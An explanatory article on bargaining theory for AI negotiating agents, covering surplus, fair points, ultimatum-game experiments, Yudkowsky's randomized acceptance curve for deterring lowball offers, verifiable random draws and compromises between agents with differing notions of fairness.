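# When AI Agents Should Burn Surplus to Avoid Being Exploited

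## What does it mean for a negotiating agent to burn surplus?

Two parties bargain when both would gain from a deal but still have to settle how much each gains. Suppose a used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only person in town who wants to buy it. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. At $5,001, the owner gains $1 and the buyer gains $2,999; at $7,999, the gains are reversed.

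Suppose the owner hands the sale to a software agent and tells it to take any price that beats keeping the car. The agent can then never leave its owner worse off, but a buyer who knows or guesses the instruction will offer $5,001 and wait. An agent that turns down $5,001, and perhaps $5,800 as well, may draw better offers. It will also meet buyers who won't raise their offers, and then the sale falls through and the two sides lose the $3,000 of value they could have shared. An agent burns surplus when it refuses, delays or shrinks a deal that would have benefited both sides.

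### Surplus, frontier and fair point

The surplus is the total gain that two parties make from a deal, compared with making no deal. In Muthoo's (2000) *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, a seller values her house at £50,000 and a buyer would pay up to £70,000, so the surplus is £20,000. In the car example, it is $3,000. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it negotiates for, and its counterpart is the human or machine it negotiates with.

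A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if there is no deal, including the value of its best alternative. If a dealer has already offered the owner $6,000, the owner compares the buyer's price with that offer instead of with the $5,000 value of keeping the car. The range of prices both sides would accept shrinks to between $6,000 and $8,000, and the surplus shrinks to $2,000. Even an agent with clever tactics will refuse good deals or accept bad ones if it gets its principal's disagreement payoff wrong.

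The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither side can gain unless the other loses. Every sale of the car between $5,000 and $8,000 lies on it, and "no sale" lies well inside it. Wanting to avoid waste is therefore a reason to make a sale, but it doesn't help to choose the price. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "there is no resting place" in such a range, because at any price at least one party would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other party knows it.

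An agent that means to refuse bad offers therefore needs a standard for what counts as bad. Its fair point is the division of the surplus that it considers fair. For the car, $6,500 seems the obvious choice because each side gains $1,500, but choosing any fair point requires assumptions. Economists represent a person's preferences with utilities, numbers that rank outcomes and measure how strongly the person prefers one to another. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set each side's utility from no deal at zero and observed that the scale of each side's utilities is still arbitrary. Multiplying all the owner's utilities by ten would change none of the owner's choices, so there is no fact about whether the owner's gain in utility equals the buyer's. Nash added assumptions, including that the two sides have equal bargaining skill, and showed that together they select the outcome with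 the largest product of the two gains. Where money is a good enough measure of utility for both sides, that outcome gives them equal money profits, which for the car means a price of $6,500, though someone who rejects the assumptions has no reason to accept that price as fair.

A principal has to choose its negotiating agent's fair point, and a counterpart may honestly choose a different one. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) recounts a negotiation between his own company and a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients so cheaply that a deal would save $5 million, and it asked for 80% of the saving. It argued that money mattered much less to it, so it needed more dollars to be equally happy. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, it could easily give up 80%. The first argument is for equalising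 the two sides' gains and the second is for equalising their sacrifices, and Nalebuff finds no theoretical reason to prefer either.

Once an agent has a fair point, exploitation means that a counterpart gets more than it would at that point by leaving the agent with less. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a game in which each chooses to cooperate or defect. Steady cooperation earns each program 12 points, and steady defection earns each 8. One program proposes that it cooperate in only three rounds while the other cooperates in all four, which would give the proposer 14 points and the other 9. This outcome is on the Pareto frontier, and it gives the other program more than the 8 points from steady defection. Yudkowsky nevertheless considers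 it obvious that a rational program should refuse, because otherwise every program that can read its code will offer it 9 points and never 12. He states that he is assuming the fair point in this example.

An agent is exploited when its owner gets less than they would at the fair point and the other side gets more. A seller's agent with a fair point of $6,500 that sells the car for $5,800 has been exploited, because the owner gains $800 and the buyer gains $2,200. If the talks collapse and both sides get nothing, the owner does even worse, but the agent has not been exploited because the buyer has not profited from its weakness.

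### The ultimatum game

Economists study refusal mostly through the ultimatum game, which reduces bargaining to one offer and one answer. A proposer offers a responder an amount *y* out of a fixed sum *p*. If the responder accepts, the responder gets *y* and the proposer keeps *p − y*, but if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The car sale becomes an ultimatum game when the buyer says "$5,300, final offer" and means it. That price would give the seller 10% of the surplus.

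The textbook solution works backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive *y*, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest possible positive amount.

Yet this is only one of many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that every possible division of the sum is the outcome of some equilibrium. Suppose a responder accepts half or more and refuses everything else. A proposer who knows this rule does best by offering exactly half, and the responder can't do better against that offer by switching rules. The same reasoning works for a rule that demands 10% or 90%. Textbooks discard all but the most lopsided of these equilibria, on the grounds that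 a self-interested responder who actually faced a low offer would drop the rule and take the money. Game theorists call the underlying requirement subgame perfection, which means that a strategy must be optimal at every point that play could reach, including points it never does reach.

People do not play the textbook solution. Werner Güth and two students ran the first experiment, published in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk gives the results in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The average offer was 37%, and the most common was half. When the subjects came back a week later, the average had slipped to 32%, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. Across the thousands of experiments since, Güth and Kocher put typical offers at 40 to 50%, with acceptance close to zero for offers much below 20%. They say that responders who refuse "burn money". But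 given how often responders refuse, a proposer earns most by offering between 40% and 50%, so the refusals leave responders better off as a group, whatever the motive behind each one.

### Judging an act and judging a policy

The textbook solution comes from judging a single act, while the refusing responder's behavior comes from judging a policy, the rule by which an agent answers every offer it might get. Once an offer of $5,300 is on the table, accepting it gains the owner $300 and refusing it gains nothing, so the agent should accept. But the agent's policy can affect which offers it gets. Suppose the buyer knows the policy and wants only to pay as little as possible. If the policy is to accept anything above $5,000, the owner gains about a dollar. If it is to refuse anything below $6,500, the owner gains $1,500, and the agent never has to refuse an offer.

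Refusing a deal can improve the price only if the counterpart is responsive, meaning that its offers depend on what it expects the agent to accept. If the counterpart posts the same price for everybody, refusal cannot change that price, so the agent's best policy is to judge each act on its own merits.

A good policy can require an act that nobody would choose at the time. If the buyer offers $5,300 anyway, the owner would rather have the $300 than refuse. Schelling built his essay around this problem, and his answer was commitment, a binding or believed policy that a party will follow even when doing so leaves them worse off. In one of his examples, a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that a principal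 can send an agent with instructions that are hard or impossible to change, so long as the other side can see them. He had messengers and boards of directors in mind, but the description also fits a program with a fixed acceptance rule, provided the counterpart can see the rule or work it out. If the rule stays hidden, it deters no one, and the program still can't adapt when refusing an offer leaves its principal worse off.

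Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested how much it matters whether the proposer can see the responder's minimum acceptable offer. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena played for 12 euros over 16 rounds, each time with a new partner. The proposer kept 2 euros if talks failed, so there were 10 euros to gain. In the ordinary version, the responder set the minimum in secret. In another, the proposer saw it before making an offer, and the responder could not accept less. If both players are purely self-interested, the proposer should take the full 10 euros when the minimum is hidden, and the responder should take it when the minimum is visible.

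Responders used their new power mildly. The binding minimums averaged about 6.4 euros, close to half of the 12, and no one demanded 10. In the late rounds, almost no money was wasted when proposers could see the minimum, while costly refusals continued in the ordinary game. Much of the waste in the ordinary game therefore seems to come from proposers misjudging what responders will accept. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the responders' restraint to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. A program that maximises its principal's money need have neither, and the logic of commitment allows it to hold out for $7,999.

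### Why talks fail when a deal was possible

An agent may let a deal fail to deter low offers or because it does not know what the other side would accept. Muthoo names commitment tactics and incomplete information as the two main causes of costly delay, and they call for different behaviour. Suppose a seller's agent refuses $6,000 for a car. If it knows that the car is worth $8,000 to the buyer, the refusal can only be a matter of policy, meant to shape what buyers offer. If the agent does not know what the buyer would pay, the refusal is also a test. A buyer who values the car at $8,000 has a lot to lose and will probably offer more, whereas one who values it at $6,100 will walk away. The agent then learns something about the buyer but loses a sale that was worth having. A record that shows only "offer $6,000, refused, no sale" is the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell from outside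 whether the agent was being firm or guessing.

When a buyer values a car at less than the seller does, there is no surplus, so failing to reach a deal burns nothing.

### Refusal, delay and smaller deals

An agent can burn surplus most directly by refusing a deal outright, but it can also do so by delaying one. Even when a strike ends in a wage agreement, the production from the weeks it lasted is lost. In an early bargaining experiment that Güth and Kocher describe, rejecting the first offer reduced the sum to be divided to a quarter of its original size.

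The agent can also agree to a smaller deal. In Yudkowsky's example, a program that regards 12 points each as fair can accept 10 for itself and 11 for a counterpart with a different idea of fairness. Both get less than 12, but more than the 8 each would get if negotiations broke down. Suppose an owner has ten cars, each worth $5,000 to the owner and $8,000 to a fleet buyer, and the buyer insists on paying $6,000 apiece when the fair price is $6,500. If the owner's agent sells only seven at $6,000, the buyer gains $14,000, which is less than the $15,000 it would have gained by buying all ten at the fair price. The owner gains $7,000, and leaving three cars unsold burns $9,000 of surplus. As Yudkowsky notes, the smaller deal deters the buyer only if it can't get the other three cars elsewhere on the same terms.

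Because of delay and shrinkage, it is also a mistake to measure waste by counting failed negotiations. The disagreement rate is the share of negotiations that end without a deal when a gain was possible. The surplus loss is the share of the possible surplus that the parties destroy. Suppose there are ten possible deals, eight with a surplus of $500 each and two with a surplus of $3,000 each, for a total of $10,000.

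| What happens | Disagreement rate | Surplus loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the $500 deals fail | 20% | 10% |
| Both $3,000 deals fail | 20% | 60% |
| All ten close, but late, at a cost of 15% each | 0% | 15% |

Larsen (2019), in *The losses from failed negotiations*, estimated both the disagreement rate and the surplus loss in the American wholesale used-car market, where a dealer whose auction bid falls short of the seller's secret reserve price canusually haggle with the seller by phone. About 35% of these negotiations failed. Larsen used the auction prices and the sellers' reactions to them to estimate what the cars were probably worth to each side, and concluded that 17 to 24% of all negotiations failed although a gain was possible. If we exclude the negotiations where no gain was possible and assume that every completed sale had some gain, the disagreement rate is roughly 21 to 27%.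 The surplus loss was 12 to 23%, or several hundred to more than a thousand dollars per car. If anything, then, the failed deals would have produced smaller gains than average. Larsen leaves open why experienced dealers lose so much surplus.

Surplus loss counts both sides' losses, so a principal bears only part of it. When the seller's agent refuses $5,300, the owner forgoes $300 and the buyer forgoes $2,700. The lower the offer, the less the owner loses by refusing it and the more the buyer loses, which is why refusal can deter low offers. But an owner with only one car to sell gets nothing in return for the lost $300 if the buyer doesn't know the agent's rule and the offer is truly final.

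A company whose agent makes thousands of such sales is in a different position. Schelling thought the advantage lay with the party that could point to many other negotiations in which a concession now would count against it, and an agent that applies the same rule to every buyer is an extreme case. Each refusal costs the company a little. It may lead later buyers to offer more, or it may only drive away people who could not have paid more. The company has to decide how many good deals to let its agent destroy to get better terms on the rest.

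## How often must an agent refuse an unfair offer to make it unprofitable?

To deter unfair offers, an agent only has to refuse them often enough that a counterpart expects to earn less from an unfair offer than from a fair one. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) suggests a rule that does this while refusing almost as rarely as possible. The responder accepts every offer at or above its fair point and decides at random whether to accept a lower one.

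### The acceptance curve

Suppose two players have $10 to divide and the responder considers $5 each fair. A proposer who offers $5 keeps $5 for certain. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects $6 × *p*, which is less than $5 whenever *p* is below 5/6, or about 83%.

The same argument works for any sum and any fair point. Let *S* be the surplus and *F* the proposer's fair share of it. A proposer who tries to keep an amount *k* that is larger than *F* offers the responder *S − k* and expects to gain *p × k*. The attempt is unprofitable if *p × k* is less than *F*, or in other words if

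*p* < *F / k*

The more the proposer tries to keep, the more often the responder has to refuse.

If the responder accepted with a probability of exactly *F / k*, the proposer would expect to gain *F* from every such offer and would have no reason to prefer a fair one. In the discussion below *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, one commenter gives the name "pirates" to agents that break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side, and points out that even a tiny penalty keeps them in line. Yudkowsky's acceptance curve adds a tiny penalty by raising the ratio to a power slightly above 1:

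*p* = (*F / k*)^1.01

The proposer's expected gain is then *F* × (*F / k*)^0.01, which is a little less than *F* and shrinks as *k* grows. For $10 and a fair point of $5 each, the curve gives these results:

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Acceptance probability | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain | Surplus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.000 | $5.00 | 0% |
| $4 | $6 | 83.2% | $4.991 | $3.33 | 16.8% |
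| $3 | $7 | 71.2% | $4.983 | $2.14 | 28.8% |
| $2 | $8 | 62.2% | $4.977 | $1.24 | 37.8% |
| $1 | $9 | 55.2% | $4.971 | $0.55 | 44.8% |

(Yudkowsky gives the proposer's gain from a $4 offer as $4.98, because he rounds the probability to 83% first.)

When an agent follows the curve in responding to low offers, its principal bears almost all of the loss from the burned surplus. If the offer is $4, for example, the responder's expected payoff is $1.67 below its fair share, while the proposer's is one cent below.

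Nobody has derived the curve from a general theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky proposed it informally and took the fair point as given. He was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both lie on the Pareto frontier and give agents no incentive to lie about their preferences. If the proof is right, an agent that wants to remove the incentive to lie must accept burning some surplus when the two sides disagree about what is fair.

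### Why other rules burn more

An agent could also refuse every offer below $5, or accept each offer with a probability equal to the share it is offered, which means a 40% chance of accepting $4 out of $10. The proposer does best by offering $5 under both rules, as under the curve, but the rules burn very different amounts of surplus. The table shows the surplus loss for each offer, with the proposer's expected gain in brackets.

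| Offer | Hard threshold at $5 | Probability equal to share | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0% ($5.00) | 50% ($2.50) | 0% ($5.00) |
| $4 | 100% ($0) | 60% ($2.40) | 17% ($4.99) |
| $3 | 100% ($0) | 70% ($2.10) | 29% ($4.98) |
| $2 | 100% ($0) | 80% ($1.60) | 38% ($4.98) |
| $1 | 100% ($0) | 90% ($0.90) | 45% ($4.97) |

An agent that accepts with probability equal to its share rejects even a fair offer half the time, so it destroys half of the surplus on average. A greedier rule doesn't solve the problem. A commenter on Kennedy's blog post *Probabilistic Negotiation* asks why the agent shouldn't accept with probability equal to the square of its share, to pull offers above half. If the surplus is $10, the proposer would do best to offer about $6.67. But the agent would accept that only 44% of the time, so it would expect to gain $2.96, much less than the $5 it could have had by accepting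 a fair offer.

No rule that deters low offers can burn much less surplus than the curve. Suppose the agent always accepts a fair offer, so that a fair proposer gains *F*, and accepts an offer that leaves the proposer *k* with probability *p*. If *p* were above *F / k*, the proposer would expect to gain more than *F* by lowballing. Since a refusal destroys the whole surplus, the expected loss on that offer is 1 − *p*, which therefore can't be less than 1 − *F / k*. For a $4 offer, the minimum is 16.7%, and the loss under the curve is 16.8%. If the agent sometimes refused fair offers, proposers would gain less from making them, so it would have to refuse low offers even more often to deter them. Among rules that deter low offers, the curve is also nearly the best for the agent, whatever the offer, because the agent's expected gain rises with the probability of acceptance.

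Refusing so rarely is a very weak deterrent. A proposer who offers $4 instead of $5 loses less than a cent on average. A program that compares expected values exactly will detect the difference, but a counterpart that estimates them roughly or enjoys a gamble may still offer $4. Raising the exponent to 2 would increase the proposer's average loss to 83 cents, but the agent would then accept $4 only 69% of the time, and its expected gain from that offer would fall from $3.33 to $2.78.

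There is evidence that people respond slowly to payoff differences much larger than a cent. In *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2022), students each made 200 offers to a computer with fixed acceptance probabilities, dividing 200 points each time. The lowest permitted offer, 50 points, was also the most profitable, with an expected gain of 66 points against 55 for an offer of 100. Even the students who could see the exact probabilities still offered 72 points on average in the last 50 rounds.

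The students who were seriously risk-averse offered more than the others, as did those who failed a simple probability test. A proposer's risk aversion helps an agent that refuses at random. For example, a proposer whose utility is the square root of the money it gets will prefer a certain $5 to a gamble on $6 if the chance of acceptance is below 91%. An agent that knew this could refuse a $4 offer about half as often as the curve specifies. The curve is designed for a counterpart that cares only about its average profit, which reasonably describes a company's program that makes thousands of small deals, but not most people.

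### How people refuse

Yudkowsky compares the curve with acceptance rates from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). In the paper's second study, 306 undergraduates in California responded to 20 offers to split $10, four at each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5. The researchers told them that each offer came from a different earlier participant. The proposer's expected gain is the acceptance rate multiplied by the amount the proposer would keep.

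| Offer | Students accepted | Proposer's expected gain | Surplus loss | Acceptance under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 4% | 100% |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 21% | 83% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 55% | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 73% | 62% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 80% | 55% |

At $4, the students were close to the curve, and a proposer who offered $4 instead of $5 would have lost 6 cents on average. Below $4, they refused much more often than deterrence requires. A proposer who offered $3 would have expected $1.65 less than one who offered $5, though any expected loss should deter a proposer who calculates correctly. Yudkowsky notices that the proposer's expected gain roughly equals the offer: $3.15 for an offer of $3, and $2.16 for an offer of $2. He calls this pattern more vengeful than his own rule, but thinks it could make sense if some responders are soft enough to tempt proposers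 into lowballing everybody.

The students also took a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well people resist intuitive but wrong answers. Reading from a graph, Yudkowsky estimates that the best-scoring group accepted $4 about 92% of the time and $5 about 99% of the time. A proposer facing only this group would have expected $5.52 from offering $4 and $4.95 from offering $5. So these students were slightly exploitable, even though they refused about half of the $3 offers.

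These rates may not hold for people in general. More than 80% of the students were women, none was older than 43, and the researchers paid only a randomly chosen few according to their decisions. Calvillo and Burgeno note that people refuse hypothetical offers more often than real ones. They also think some low scorers may have refused offers because they didn't understand the game.

Other groups refuse at different rates. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011) reports that people accepted 98% of even splits, 45% of 7:3 splits, 17% of 8:2 splits and 11% of 9:1 splits, an even harsher response to the lowest offers. *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30%,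 while American students were more willing to accept low offers.

An agent should distinguish between proposers who choose to be unfair and proposers who have no choice, as people seem to do. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders were much more likely to accept $2 if they knew that the rules prevented the proposer from offering more.

### When the counterpart can offer again

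So far, a refusal has ended the talks. In most real negotiations the counterpart can come back with another offer, and then an agent that applies the curve to each offer separately is easy to exploit. Suppose a proposer opens with a 9:1 split in its own favour. The agent accepts with a probability of 55.2%. If it refuses, the proposer offers 5:5, which the agent always accepts. The proposer's expected gain is

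0.552 × $9 + 0.448 × $5 = $7.21

and the agent expects only $2.79. A more patient proposer, who starts at $1 and raises the offer by a dollar after each refusal, expects to gain $8.33. Neither proposer burns any surplus, since every negotiation ends in a deal, but the agent does far worse than at its fair point.

It doesn't help to refuse only those later offers that are below the fair point, because the second offer in the example is fair. The agent could refuse everything after its first refusal, including fair offers, which would restore the one-offer game. Or it could remain willing to accept a fair offer later and be stricter at the start. If it will always accept 5:5 later, a proposer who opens by trying to keep *k* expects

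*p × k* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Because *k* is larger than *F*, this is more than *F* for any *p* above zero. An agent that would still accept a fair deal after refusing must therefore refuse every unfair offer that comes before it. The curve becomes a hard threshold again, and random acceptance is useful only for the last offer.

If delay is costly, the agent can accept unfair offers slightly more often. Suppose each refusal costs 10% of the surplus. A later even split is then worth $4.50 to the proposer instead of $5, so the agent can accept an opening 9:1 split up to 11% of the time without making that offer profitable.

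In *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003), pairs of subjects divided 25 tokens. After each refusal, the proposer could either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game with nothing for either side. The average accepted offer was 13.34 tokens. If both players cared only about money, the responder should have held out for 24, because the proposer would always rather concede another token than end the game.

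Responders could refuse anything below 12 tokens without risk. But when they refused 13, the proposer walked away in 25 out of 128 cases, so holding out for 14 lost them tokens on average. 13% of the games ended without a deal. Responders were right to refuse early low offers, but they should have accepted once the offers became fair.

The responders' advantage depended on having no deadline. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last seconds and make an offer that the responder has no time to refuse safely. The average accepted offer fell to 11.48 tokens with a three-minute deadline and to 10.52 with a one-minute deadline. An agent that plans to refuse until it gets a fair offer should consider who will be able to make the last offer.

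A rule against second chances also hurts honest counterparts. Suppose a buyer offers $5,300 for the car from the earlier example, is refused, and then learns that somebody else has bought the other car she was considering. Her disagreement payoff has fallen, so she comes back with $6,500. The agent can't distinguish this from the second step of the 9:1 trick by looking at the offers alone. If it refuses her, it burns the $3,000 surplus from a deal that both sides would have considered fair.

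It seems better for the agent to refuse all unfair offers during the talks, tell the counterpart that it will do so, and make its random draw only once, when the counterpart calls an offer final. The buyer in the example can then return with $6,500 and get the car, as long as she didn't call her first offer final. If the draw tells the agent to refuse a final offer, the agent has to stick to that refusal, because otherwise every counterpart will make several final offers. It could make an exception for counterparts that can prove their circumstances have changed, for example with a record of the other car's sale. Some honest buyers will have no proof, and the agent will lose those deals.

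### What the agent has to know about the counterpart

To use the curve, an agent must know how much the counterpart would gain. In the laboratory, it can subtract the offer from $10, but a seller's agent doesn't see what a car is worth to the buyer. Suppose the agent believes the car is worth $8,000 to the buyer, which makes the fair price $6,500, and the buyer makes a final offer of $5,800. The buyer would keep $2,200 instead of its fair $1,500, so the agent should accept about 68% of the time.

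If the car is really worth only $7,000 to the buyer, the fair price is $6,000 and the agent should accept the low offer 83% of the time. It is then refusing almost twice as often as it needs to, which burns surplus needlessly. If the car is worth $9,000 to the buyer, the fair price is $7,000, and the buyer expects about $2,170 from the low offer but only $2,000 from a fair one. Buyers therefore have a reason to make the agent underestimate the car's value to them, because lowballing then becomes profitable.

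The agent also needs to know what the counterpart gets if there is no deal. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives an example in which two programs play a repeated game. Over three rounds, each earns $6 if they always cooperate and $3 if they never do. One program insists on a pattern of play that would give it $7 and the other $4. Its fair gain over no deal is $3 and it demands a gain of $4, so the other program must accept less than three quarters of the time to make the demand unprofitable. Arbital suggests 74%, which gives the demanding program an expected $5.96, slightly less than the fair $6, and the other program $3.74. If the other program had left the $3 no-deal payoff out of its calculation, it would have set the limit at 6/7, or about 86%. At that rate, the demanding program would expect $6.43, so its demand would be profitable.

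No acceptance rate will deter a buyer that can get the same unfair price elsewhere at no extra cost, as the fleet buyer could in the earlier example.

### Proving that the draw was random

Once an agent has received a low offer, it would do better for its principal by accepting and pretending it had drawn "accept", even if it drew "refuse". If the counterpart expects this, the agent's refusal probabilities won't deter it from making low offers. A human who refuses low offers out of anger doesn't have this problem, because the anger motivates them to follow through.

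Kennedy, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, used a published curve with an employer. Before an annual performance review, Kennedy told the boss that the probability of staying would be 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being placed on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and Kennedy rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. Kennedy rolled in private to avoid giving early notice of a job search, and would have been tempted to ignore an inconvenient result. The case shows that someone can state such a policy to a boss who is used to thinking about risk, but it isn't evidence that the policy raised the rating. A commenter warned that in most workplaces it would cause a lasting loss of trust.

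Kennedy also offered to make the draw checkable by hashing the seed of a random number generator, though the boss thought this unnecessary. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can compute the hash, but in practice nobody can recover the data from the hash or find other data that produces the same one. The agent picks a secret number as the seed and publishes its hash before the offer arrives. Afterwards it reveals the number, and the counterpart checks that it matches the hash and leads to the announced decision.

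This stops the agent from changing its number after seeing the offer, but the agent could still have chosen a number that always leads to acceptance. To prevent that, the counterpart can supply its own random number after the agent publishes the hash, and the two sides can use the sum to settle the draw. The counterpart must also fix its offer before the agent reveals its number, since it could otherwise work out the result of the draw and offer just enough to be accepted.

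An agent that makes thousands of deals can also support its claims with its record. It should have refused about 17 of every 100 final offers of $4, and if it has refused none, counterparts will know that it doesn't follow its stated curve. But neither hashes nor records force an agent to follow a random draw. For that, the principal has to give up its power to overrule the agent, which is the kind of commitment Schelling described.

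### Would a published threshold deter as well?

Another commenter on Kennedy's post asks what the randomness is for. A counterpart that calculates correctly will offer half whether the agent publishes the curve or announces that it will refuse anything less than half. One that is too optimistic may expect to be lucky in the draw, so the curve could lead to more low offers than a threshold would. In the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, visible minimums almost eliminated waste without any randomness, which supports this objection.

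A threshold works well if the proposer can adjust and both sides have nearly the same idea of fairness, as they seem to have had in that experiment. Yudkowsky worries about a proposer who sincerely believes that $4.99 is fair and won't offer more. An agent with a threshold of $5 then burns the entire $10 over a cent, while an agent that follows the curve accepts 99.8% of the time.

The same commenter raises the case of a proposer who has already locked in an offer of 20% before hearing about the agent's curve. Refusing can no longer change that offer, but if the agent made an exception for locked-in offers, counterparts would have a reason to lock theirs in. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an agent that makes the offers. If it faces a robot designed to refuse anything below $9, it should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, or people will profit from building such robots. When both sides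 hold firm, more surplus burns, but a random rule still lets some deals go through.

The better rule for the agent depends on which proposers it meets. Suppose some are stubborn and will never offer more than $4, while others are gamblers, who would offer $5 to an agent with a threshold but will try $4 against the curve because doing so lowers their average payoff by less than a cent. With the curve instead of the threshold, the agent gains $3.33 on average from each stubborn proposer and loses $1.67 on each gambler. The curve is therefore better if there is more than about one stubborn proposer for every two gamblers. The agent can also use a steeper curve. With an exponent of 1.1, a gambler would lose 9 cents on average by offering $4, and the agent would still get $3.27 from each stubborn proposer.

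## What is lost when both sides refuse to give way?

The acceptance curve deals with a counterpart that lowballs to see what it can get. But a counterpart may sincerely believe it deserves more and have its own rule for refusing offers it considers unfair. If each side insists on its own fair point, they burn the whole surplus, even when the two points are close together.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* looks for deals that both sides could accept without giving anyone a reason to ask for more. Its two programs, from the earlier example, earn 12 points each by cooperating and 8 each without a deal. Program A considers 12 each fair. Program B thinks that split favours A and considers 11 for A and 13 for itself fair. (No pattern of play in the four-round game gives exactly 11 and 13, so it is easier to imagine that the programs have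 24 points to divide and get 8 each if they fail to agree. The surplus is then 8 points.)

Program A should refuse (11, 13). If it accepted, B would gain a point by having a different idea of fairness, and other programs would have a reason to adopt the same idea. But A can accept (10, 11). A gets two points less than it considers fair, but B gets 11 points instead of the 12 it could have had by agreeing to an equal split, so nobody has a reason to imitate B's larger claim. B can accept the deal for the same reason, since A gets 10 points instead of the 11 that B would have given it.

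An agent may accept less than its fair share only if the counterpart also gets less than it would under the outcome the agent considers fair. The counterpart's loss can be much smaller than the agent's.

Each agent prepares a list of fallback deals that starts at the deal it considers fair and gets worse for both sides. Yudkowsky's example begins with (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), so the agent loses two points at each step and the counterpart loses one. Unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two should reach a deal somewhere in between. An agent can end its list well above the no-deal outcome if the later deals would be too lopsided. It should not make its list more generous for counterparts with extreme ideas of fairness, because that would reward those ideas.

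### How small can the penalty be?

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule with no penalty, under which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. Program A gets the 11 points B would give it, and B gets the 12 points A would give it, so only one point is burned. Another commenter suggested that A accept (11, 13) with 80% probability, which is the acceptance curve without its tiny penalty.

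| Outcome | A's points | B's points | Surplus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives in | 11 | 13 | 0% |
| Armstrong's rule | 11 | 12 | 12.5% |
| A accepts (11, 13) 80% of the time | 10.4 | 12 | 20% |
| Yudkowsky's example of a compromise | 10 | 11 | 37.5% |
| No deal | 8 | 8 | 100% |

Under Armstrong's rule, exaggerating neither helps nor hurts the side that does it, because each side's payoff depends only on the other side's idea of fairness. If B claims 15 points instead of 13, B still gets 12, but A's payoff falls from 11 to 9. B is indifferent between these outcomes, so it will choose the larger claim if it breaks ties spitefully. B could also demand a favour in return for keeping its claim low. One commenter replied that every bargaining procedure is open to this kind of pressure.

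Yudkowsky also wanted a penalty because some agents are pushovers. Suppose a tenth of the agents B meets will accept 11 points and let it have 13. If the rest follow Armstrong's rule and give B 12, then B averages 12.1 points by claiming 13 and only 12 by claiming 12. To make the larger claim unprofitable, the others would have to give B less than about 11.9 points. If they don't, more programs will claim 13. When two of them meet, each will allow the other only 11, which burns a quarter of the surplus.

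The commenter who raised the problem of spiteful agents called punishment the "training wheels" of cooperation. The commenter thought that highly intelligent agents that can read each other's decision procedures perfectly could shrink the penalty almost to zero, while agents that trust each other less need a larger one.

A large penalty is expensive when two honest agents disagree. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a forum post from 2026, describes agents that lock in incompatible demands and then fall back on their outside options, such as leaving the resource alone or fighting over it. A commenter there suggests a milder arrangement. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each allows the other 49%, then destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, since

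47 = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47)

Together they burn only 6% of the pie. The same calculation works for other penalties and other claims.

| Penalty per point of shortfall | Both claim 51% | One claims 70%, the other 51% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% and 49% | 49% and 30% |
| 0.1 points | 48.8% and 48.8% | 46.7% and 27.7% |
| 0.5 points | 47% and 47% | 28% and 9% |

Without a penalty, an agent that raises its claim from 51% to 70% loses nothing, and the two sides burn 21% of the pie. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent loses about 2 points and the two sides burn 26%. With a penalty of 0.5, it loses 19 points, but the two sides burn 63%. A small penalty seems better unless pushovers are common, because most of the waste with a small penalty comes from the incompatible claims, not the penalty.

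One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed a way to avoid burning any surplus. If Alice and Bob disagree, each gets what the other considers fair, and a third agent, Charlie, takes what is left. Charlie likewise lets the others take the leftovers from his own disagreements. But Alice could bribe Charlie to share the leftovers with her, which would again reward her for exaggerating what she considers fair. The commenter suggests leaving each side with slightly less if bribes are possible but hard to hide, and adding more agents if bribes are easy to hide.

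These compromises work only if the parties can shrink the deal. An owner with ten cars can sell seven, but an owner with one car has to use a lottery or a delay.

### Does an acceptable compromise always exist?

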